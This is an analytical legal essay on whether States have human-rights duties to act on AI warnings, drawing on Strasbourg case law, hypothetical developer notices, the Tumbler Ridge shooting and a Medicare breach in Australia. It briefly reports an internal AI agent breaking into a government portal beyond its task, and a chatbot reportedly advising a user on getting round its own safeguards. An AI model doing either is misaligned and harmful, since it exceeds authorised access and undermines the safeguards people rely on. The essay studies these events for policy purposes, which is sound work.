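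Druzin and colleagues answer that international law asks States to choose cost-effective precautions, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety. Under a cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, a State may do nothing if the activity's benefits appear to outweigh its costs. Druzin and colleagues add that Cass Sunstein, whose book *Laws of Fear* is a standard criticism of excessive precaution, accepts a wide margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. The answer works for inexpensive measures but does not show that a State must halt a whole industry. It is also debatable whether extinction from AI meets Sunstein's condition, since several groups of forecasters have estimated its probability.

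A government might also argue that acting alone would achieve nothing, since the leading developers are elsewhere and, as many of their employees say, no country will slow down by itself. The Court did not accept a similar argument from Switzerland, whose share of global emissions is small. Under the Osman test, a measure need only be reasonably capable of reducing the danger. But any Swiss emissions cut keeps some carbon out of the atmosphere, whereas a strict AI rule in one small country might not change how any frontier model is trained.

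### When a government endorses a warning

At Beslan, Russia's own orders proved that officials had taken the threat seriously. Some governments have publicly endorsed warnings about AI. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then British deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which repeats the Center for AI Safety's statement almost word for word. Druzin and colleagues quote the speech as a sign that politicians are beginning to recognise the danger.

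In a case against the United Kingdom, the speech would help to prove that the government had received the warning and that the warning was credible, since a government can hardly dismiss as fanciful a risk it has urged the world to prioritise. It would prove less than the Russian orders did, because a speech about extinction shows only that ministers knew of a kind of danger, which is not enough for the operational duty. Endorsement by a UN official proves even less, because Türk does not speak for any State and the Human Rights Council, as The Next Web notes, cannot bind States.

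If endorsements count as evidence, ministers may decide to say less. The worry is greater for governments that investigate, because one that sets up a testing institute collects alarming results that lawyers can use after a disaster. A government that never investigates has no such results on file. The Italian authorities had a file of this kind from their own parliamentary commissions.

The words "ought to have known" in the Osman test remove part of this incentive. A court can remove more of it by treating honest inquiry favourably. The judge in the Omagh case accepted a reasoned decision to dismiss a warning, and a government that tested a model, judged the danger small and recorded why would be in a similar position. The incentive would remain for a government that expected to find a danger and did not intend to act on it.

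### A duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues base their argument on the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law. Under this principle, States should not postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. Druzin and colleagues regard it as a general principle of international law and use it to interpret the right to life. They argue that if States had to protect life only from a "real and immediate risk", human rights law would offer little protection against grave but uncertain dangers.

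Their best support comes from *General comment No. 36* (2018) by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 6 of this treaty protects the right to life. In the Committee's view, States must protect life against "reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies, and can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The Committee did not require the threat to be immediate, but it added that protective measures should not impose disproportionate burdens on the State. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, explained that States have to deal with the causes of a danger because they cannot intervene at the last minute.

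Druzin and colleagues infer from this and from the Strasbourg cases on dangerous activities that States must keep assessing the risks of AI and must have rules on licensing, security and supervision that oblige developers to take practical precautions.

Several steps in the argument are open to challenge:

- The Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach expressly for environmental harm. Extending it to AI is the authors' own step, which they defend on the ground that judges should interpret the right to life so that it protects people effectively.
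- They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered a threat to life from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. But the islanders who complained lost on the right to life. The majority thought that ten to fifteen years left Australia time to protect or relocate them, and found breaches only of other rights.
- They would like developers to have to prove that their products are safe before selling them. They concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills between Argentina and Uruguay.
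- The Committee's comments do not bind the judges in Strasbourg.

These objections weaken the argument from the precautionary principle more than they weaken its conclusion. In *Öneryıldız* the European Court held that the regulatory duty covers any activity, public or private, in which the right to life may be at stake. Developing models that can attack critical infrastructure fits that description, even without a theory about extinction. On this view the duty to regulate does not depend on warnings. Warnings matter because they show a government which dangers its rules should address, and a State that ignored them would find it harder to defend rules that left those dangers out.

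It is less clear what a court would find missing. Druzin and colleagues expressly leave open what form regulation should take. The EU's AI Act already has rules on incident reporting and risk assessment for the largest models. Its bans, as The Next Web points out, concern uses such as social scoring, and none limits a system's capabilities. But the Court usually leaves the choice of means to the State, so it would probably accept a reasonable framework that officials enforced. A government that had no relevant rules, or never applied the ones it had, would be easier to fault.

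The precautionary principle also has a weaker, much better established reading, which permits States to regulate but does not oblige them to. In a dispute over a ban on asbestos, the appeal body of the World Trade Organization held that a government may rely in good faith on a qualified minority of scientists. A State that restricts a model because of the warnings could use the same reasoning if a developer or another government sued it. Doubts about extinction are therefore not a legal reason for a State to think it may not act.

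### A duty to find out more

A State that does not know whether a warning is right can investigate it. The European Court of Human Rights touched on this in *Tagayeva* when it noted the experts' view that "complementary information" should have been available to the authorities from covert sources. That passage can support the idea that officials who have some of the information must look for the rest.

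The passage is limited as authority because the finding of a breach did not depend on it, and because the ministries had a firm lead. A duty to investigate without any lead would have no natural end, because a State could always investigate more.

Arguably, the AI warnings are themselves a lead, because they identify a few companies, a type of product and several abilities that testers can measure. The relevant information exists, much of it in the developers' own test results. The Maltese judgment also supports this argument.

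Inquiry is also less burdensome than the other measures. A government could make one body responsible for the question, ask developers for their assessments, test models itself or with other States, and record its conclusions. Judges seem to need less information before they expect a State to take an easy precaution, as in *Kotilainen*. Countries that cannot examine the most advanced models alone can rely on another country's tests or help fund a shared institute.

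Governments have begun to accept something like this duty by treaty. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2024, requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. The treaty does not mention extinction, and this requirement covers uses of AI rather than the development of increasingly powerful models.

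A duty to inquire is the best supported of the possible legal effects of a general warning, although no court has yet applied it to AI. Under that duty, a State would be liable only if the families showed that a reasonable inquiry might have led to some step that reduced the danger. They could show this if, for example, the developer had test results that revealed the problem and would have shared them on request. They would probably fail if the model's behaviour had surprised everyone who tested it.

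### Who could sue before anyone is harmed

Relatives of the dead can bring a case to Strasbourg after a disaster, as the Beslan families did. Bringing a claim to prevent a disaster is much harder, because only someone who claims to be a victim of a violation may apply. The Court does not accept an *actio popularis*, a claim on behalf of the general public.

The climate cases show how strict the rule is. The summary of the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) refers to an "especially high threshold" for individuals, which the four women who applied in their own names did not meet. On the same day the Court rejected a complaint by Damien Carême, a former mayor of Grande-Synthe on the French coast, who no longer lived there. The Court's *Press country profile* (2026) for France lists his case with *Le Mailloux v. France*,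 a failed complaint about the handling of Covid-19 by an applicant who criticised national policy without showing how it affected him personally. Anyone who sued over the risk of human extinction would face the same problem, since the danger is the same for everybody.

An older decision is closer to the AI case. In 1995, residents of French Polynesia complained about France's decision to resume nuclear tests in the Pacific. The former European Commission of Human Rights held that they could not claim to be victims, because invoking the inherent risks of nuclear energy was not enough. They had to show, in some detail, that the authorities had taken too few precautions and that harm to them was sufficiently probable. A claimant relying on general AI warnings could seldom show both.

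Associations have a better chance, but perhaps only in climate cases. The Court let the Swiss association sue because of the special features of climate change. Nine months later, in the Italian waste case, it rejected the associations by six votes to one (European Court of Human Rights, 2025). It also turned away individuals who lived outside the officially listed municipalities. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* records that the Swiss Government rejected wider standing for associations in climate cases.

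National courts may be more open to such claims. Dutch law allows associations to sue in the public interest, and in Urgenda (2019) the Dutch Supreme Court relied on Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention to uphold an order for deeper emissions cuts. Claimants in a similar case about AI would still need to identify the measure the government had wrongly failed to take.

### Which State would have to answer

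Most frontier developers are American, and the United States is not a party to the European Convention. But it has been bound by the International Covenant since 1992, and the UN Human Rights Committee considers that States must regulate companies based in their territory whose activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on life abroad. That duty would cover an American developer whose model killed people in Europe. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that the Committee's reading of jurisdiction arguably goes further than the usual test of power or effective control over a person.

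The United States has rejected that reading. It has also not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee, so the European families could not bring a case there. Another State could complain, but the Committee's conclusions would not be binding.

The families would do better to sue their own government. A State must protect people within its jurisdiction from private actors wherever those actors come from, so the developer's nationality is no defence, though it affects which measures the State can take. French officials cannot inspect a laboratory in California, but they can set conditions for selling a model in France, ask the developer for information, and prepare hospitals and power networks for an attack.

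French residents could not easily sue another European government. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the United Kingdom is a party to the Convention, so British residents could argue that their government had supervised the company too little. The same claim by French residents would be harder because of *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), in which young people in Portugal sued many States over their emissions. The Court refused to treat the applicants as within the jurisdiction of every country whose emissions affected them.

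Under the AI Act, developers report serious incidents mainly to the European Commission's AI Office, but the EU has not joined the Convention. The Court has not decided whether each member State is treated as knowing about a warning that reached the Office, so families suing France would need evidence that the Office had passed the warning on, and to whom.

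## An AI warning specific enough to compare with Beslan

A developer can know far more about a coming attack than its public warnings contain. It can see what users type into its models, and it may learn that someone has broken into its systems. General warnings about AI do not trigger the operational duty, but passing such information to a government might. In each of the three invented notices below, a frontier AI developer writes to the interior ministry of a State bound by the Convention.

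- Notice A: the developer's next model, due for release in three months, could help attackers cause mass deaths.
- Notice B: a group, which the developer names, has stolen a model that can break into well-defended computer systems. The group can run its copy without safeguards.
- Notice C: the developer has traced several accounts to a group whose members are using its model to plan an attack next week on hospitals in one region. They intend to disable the computers on which intensive care depends.

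| Element | Beslan | Notice A | Notice B | Notice C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Fighters in the border forest | Fails: no attacker | Passes: a named group | Passes: the group behind the accounts |
| Method | Hostage-taking | Fails: no method given | Partly: some kind of cyberattack | Passes: disabling hospital computers |
| Area | Districts along one border | Fails | Fails | Passes: one region |
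| Type of target | Schools | Fails | Fails | Passes: hospitals |
| Date | 1 September | Fails: only a release date | Fails | Passes: next week |
| Past pattern | Three earlier mass hostage-takings | Fails | Depends on police files | Depends on police files |
| Operational duty | Yes | No | Possibly, to pursue the group | Yes |

### The detail that tips the balance

Notice A is better evidence than an open letter, because a company is writing about its own product to officials who can reply. But the police would have nobody to look for and no place to guard. The best argument for an operational duty would compare Notice A with the methane report at Ümraniye, which also named no attacker or date but pointed to a remedy. Notice A concerns one product, and the obvious precaution is to hold back its release until the safeguards work.

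The comparison has two weaknesses. The model becomes lethal only if someone decides to use it in an attack, whereas the methane could explode without anyone's involvement. The ministry may also lack the power to take the precaution. If it cannot legally delay a release, it does not breach the operational duty by failing to do so, although the State may have breached its regulatory duty by not giving it that power.

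In Notice B, officials know who is dangerous and what tool the group has, but not what it wants. The group may intend to sell the model or extort money from the developer, and neither plan would necessarily threaten anyone's life. Police files could provide some evidence of its aims. If they showed that the group had attacked hospitals or power networks before, the theft would be new information about a known danger, which the applicants in the Moscow theatre case lacked. Without such a history, Notice B would probably fail the Osman test.

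The duty of diligence from the Kauhajoki case may be harder to apply to Notice B, although both involve a dangerous object in unsafe hands. The Finnish police had one pistol to collect, whereas the group in Notice B may have copied the model many times, so seizing one computer might achieve little. Whether the duty applies would depend on whether anyone knows where the group is. If its members live in the State that receives the notice, police can search their homes and arrest them for the theft, and a court could fault officers who did not try. If nobody knows where they are, the ministry can do little beyond alerting other governments and the operators of likely targets.

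Notice C contains everything a developer could be expected to know. The reference to intensive care matters because an attack on computers threatens life only indirectly. If the group planned only to steal patient records, Article 2 would hardly apply.

The region is the most important detail in Notice C because it identifies both the people at risk and the State that has to protect them. Without the date, police could still trace the group and hospitals could still strengthen their defences. If the notice mentioned only an attack on some public service in the region, police would still have reason to search for the group. Without the region, the warning would cover every hospital in the world, and the ministry could not tell whether its residents were in danger. That problem did not arise at Beslan, where the camp, the border and the school were all in Russia, but a large developer has users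 in many countries.

Notice C still differs from the Beslan papers because no official has yet judged the threat serious. If a ministry forwards the notice with instructions, those instructions will be proof of that judgment, as the Russian orders were. A ministry that rejects the notice will need to record its reasons, as the police did in the assessment that the judge accepted in the Omagh case.

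### What the State would have to do

The developer holds the evidence behind Notice C, so the ministry should immediately ask for the messages, the connection records and the reasoning that linked the accounts to one group. The author of the messages might be a novelist, or a security company rehearsing an attack. Officials should test these explanations while they prepare for an attack, because a week is too short to do one after the other.

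The developer may refuse to hand over private messages without a court order. After a school shooting in Canada in February 2026, the FBI used subpoenas and search warrants to obtain the attacker's chats from Discord, a messaging platform, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (2026). Prosecutors would therefore have to be involved from the first day, along with foreign prosecutors if the developer is abroad. The ministry should also ask the developer to consult the police before closing the accounts. Closing them cuts off the group's access to the model, but it may alert the members or send them to another service where nobody is watching.

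One body has to take charge, because the work involves several departments. The police look for the group, the health ministry deals with the hospitals, and computer security specialists need technical details that only the developer has. The interior ministry could lead if it can give the others instructions.

In this case a warning provides much of the protection, because hospital staff who know of the danger can disconnect vulnerable systems, print patient lists and postpone operations. Guarding every school near Beslan, by contrast, would have needed many police officers. If publicity would help the attackers, the authorities could tell hospital managers but not the public. They should then send specialists to the hospitals with the weakest defences, arrange for ambulances to go elsewhere if a hospital fails, and check that each hospital has carried out its instructions. The Colombian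 case suggests that if the week passes quietly, officials still need a reason to stand down.

The list is shorter for Notice B. The State would have to find out what the model can do, assign one body to trace the group, and pass the group's name to other governments. It could also send operators of power networks and hospitals technical advice on the weaknesses the model exploits. No court could reasonably expect the State to guard a particular building.

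### Tumbler Ridge

The Canadian shooting shows what can happen when a company has some of this information and the police do not. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny of other online activity* reports that she shot her mother and sibling at home before killing an educator and five students at a school.

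OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the shootings, and did not tell the police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had considered a referral but found no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI added that unannounced police visits can distress people and raise privacy concerns. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's monitoring systems had flagged conversations describing violent scenarios and that employees discussed going to the police. OpenAI has an interest in defending its decision, but it gained nothing by admitting that it had considered a referral, and the Canadian police confirm that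 it contacted them after the shootings.

Even if OpenAI had reported her in June 2025, the police would probably not have had enough to meet the Osman test. On the company's account there was no credible or imminent plan, so there would have been no target or date. But the police already knew of her mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, which were later returned. A report that she had used a chatbot in furtherance of violence might have been a good reason to look at the guns again. Doing so would have been close to the small precaution that the European Court expected of Finland in the Kauhajoki case.

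OpenAI's threshold for a referral closely resembles the "real and immediate risk" of the Osman test. A company that reports only at that level withholds vaguer information that police could use to take a modest precaution. OpenAI's employees also had to judge the risk with only part of the evidence, presumably without knowing about the guns. The European Court of Human Rights allows the police discretion partly because they have access to intelligence, which a company's staff lack.

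There was more information outside the banned account. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after the police had published her name. In October the FBI accused James Bryant, of Bellingham in Washington State, of conspiracy to murder. It alleged that he and Van Rootselaar had spent months on Discord discussing tactics, locations and weapons. If the allegation is right, these chats would have been far more useful than the banned account. But a company that stores messages may not have read them.

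The consequences in Canada have been mostly promises and proposals. OpenAI told the federal minister for AI, Evan Solomon, that it would improve its detection of banned users who return, strengthen its rules on contacting the police and give them a direct point of contact. The government of British Columbia is suing the company over its alleged role in the attack. In September the magazine Mother Jones published what it presented as details of the conversations, including advice from ChatGPT on getting round its own safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that the province's attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone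 is accountable for AI.

Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, wrote that it was unclear whether he meant a new law or Bill C-34, which the government had introduced in June. That bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly" and require crisis protocols for cases involving violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A parliamentary committee was still examining the bill in early December, according to *Minister Anandasangaree Warns of Online Radicalization of Canadian Youth*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics.

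### The notice to Australia

In Australia a notice did arrive, but late and in the wrong place. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by Services Australia. The agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence the agent had accessed patient records. Nobody's life was at risk, so the incident is relevant here only for how the information was passed on.

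Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message on Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

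Suppose Notice C had arrived in the same way, with the attack planned for the following Thursday. At the same pace, the Prime Minister's office would have heard of it two days after the attack. Staff would probably have moved faster if they had read that patients might die, but they would still have lost the first day and a half, when the email sat unopened.

Under the Convention, the State would probably be treated as knowing of the warning from the email's arrival, or from the next day at the latest. It would not matter that the Prime Minister had not heard. An agency that invites security reports ought to know what they contain, even if nobody has read the email. The developer's poor choice of address would make a short delay easier to excuse but would not excuse a long one.

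Australia also had its own evidence, because the agent had broken into a government server. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach. Australia's evidence resembles the telephone records that went unexamined before the Omagh bombing. If an attack like this had threatened lives, a court could ask whether officials should have noticed it in June, well before OpenAI did.

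The Australian response has gone further than the Canadian one. In October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the Government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, but the third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the Government "consider" mandatory reporting within set time limits. The Government plans legislation for 2027.

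### When a State ought to know what a company knows

Neither Canada nor Australia is a party to the Convention, so the European Court will not rule on either event. A private company's knowledge does not become the State's merely because the company does business there. After a similar event in Europe, families would therefore have to show that officials ought to have obtained the information.

The Maltese asbestos case offers only a partial model, because the research there was published and would normally have reached Maltese doctors. Officials don't see a company's internal files unless the State creates a channel for them. So it seems fair to say that a State ought to have known what a company knew if officials had a reason to ask and a lawful way to do so. No court has laid down this test for AI companies.

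Under this test, much depends on whether the authorities had a first hint. If a developer tells a ministry that it has closed a violent group's accounts but gives no details, the ministry ought to know whatever a phone call would have revealed. If a developer publishes a finding that its model is dangerous, a government testing institute ought to ask for the results behind it. But in June 2025 the Canadian police apparently had no reason to think that OpenAI knew anything about Van Rootselaar, and they could not have asked every technology company about every troubled person whose guns they had once removed.

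A wider test would make States responsible for anything typed into a chatbot, and they could meet that responsibility only by reading everyone's messages. This would conflict with the right to private life in Article 8. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, told The Straits Times that it would be a mistake to let AI companies become a "private surveillance wing of law enforcement".

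### The missing reporting rule

If officials had no reason to ask, the families could argue that the State should have required the company to tell them. This claim falls under the regulatory duty. Officials cannot supervise a danger that only a company can see, and a reporting rule costs the State little compared with inspecting every model. Industry resistance also seems weak. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*, a Czech report, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome such a law, and that disclosure had until then been entirely voluntary.

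The main argument against the claim is that States may choose their own means. A government could place evaluators inside companies or test the models itself, and a court might accept either as an adequate substitute for a reporting rule. Neither the Beslan judgment nor the judgments on natural and industrial hazards depended on the lack of a rule requiring a private company to report what it knew. A missing rule is therefore best seen as evidence of a regulatory failure. The case for a breach is strongest where the State had no other way of learning about the danger.

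The families would also have to connect the missing rule with the harm. In the Australian case, a deadline of fifteen days from discovery, as in California, would have brought the notice by 27 August instead of 10 September. No reporting deadline could have brought it in June, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done. Only a duty to monitor agents while they run could have led to notice that early.

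A rule that copied OpenAI's own threshold would have changed nothing at Tumbler Ridge, unless the police had applied it differently. The rule would have needed a lower threshold, such as the one David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, proposed in October. He wanted social media and AI companies to report any conversation they become aware of in which users discuss harming others. Existing AI reporting laws focus on incidents involving the models themselves, so it is doubtful that they would cover Notice C, in which the danger comes from users. They fit Notice B better, since a stolen model would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code of practice.

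A low threshold for reporting can lead companies to report many innocent people. Heidi Tworek, a professor of history and public policy at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that social media platforms have no blanket duty to report harmful content to the police because of concerns about over-reporting and the policing of vulnerable people. Many users who write that they will kill someone do not mean it. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its software flags 90 of them, along with one in every 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 innocent people. If the company reported everyone flagged, fewer than one report in a hundred would concern a real plan. If its reviewers first cleared 95 per cent of the innocent users and none of the attackers, about one report in seven would.

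Police could work with one in seven, but hardly with one in a hundred. A government that wants to learn of plans like the one in Notice C therefore has to require human review as well as reports, and employ enough people to read them. If it adopts the rule but leaves the reports unread, they will be the families' best evidence against it.
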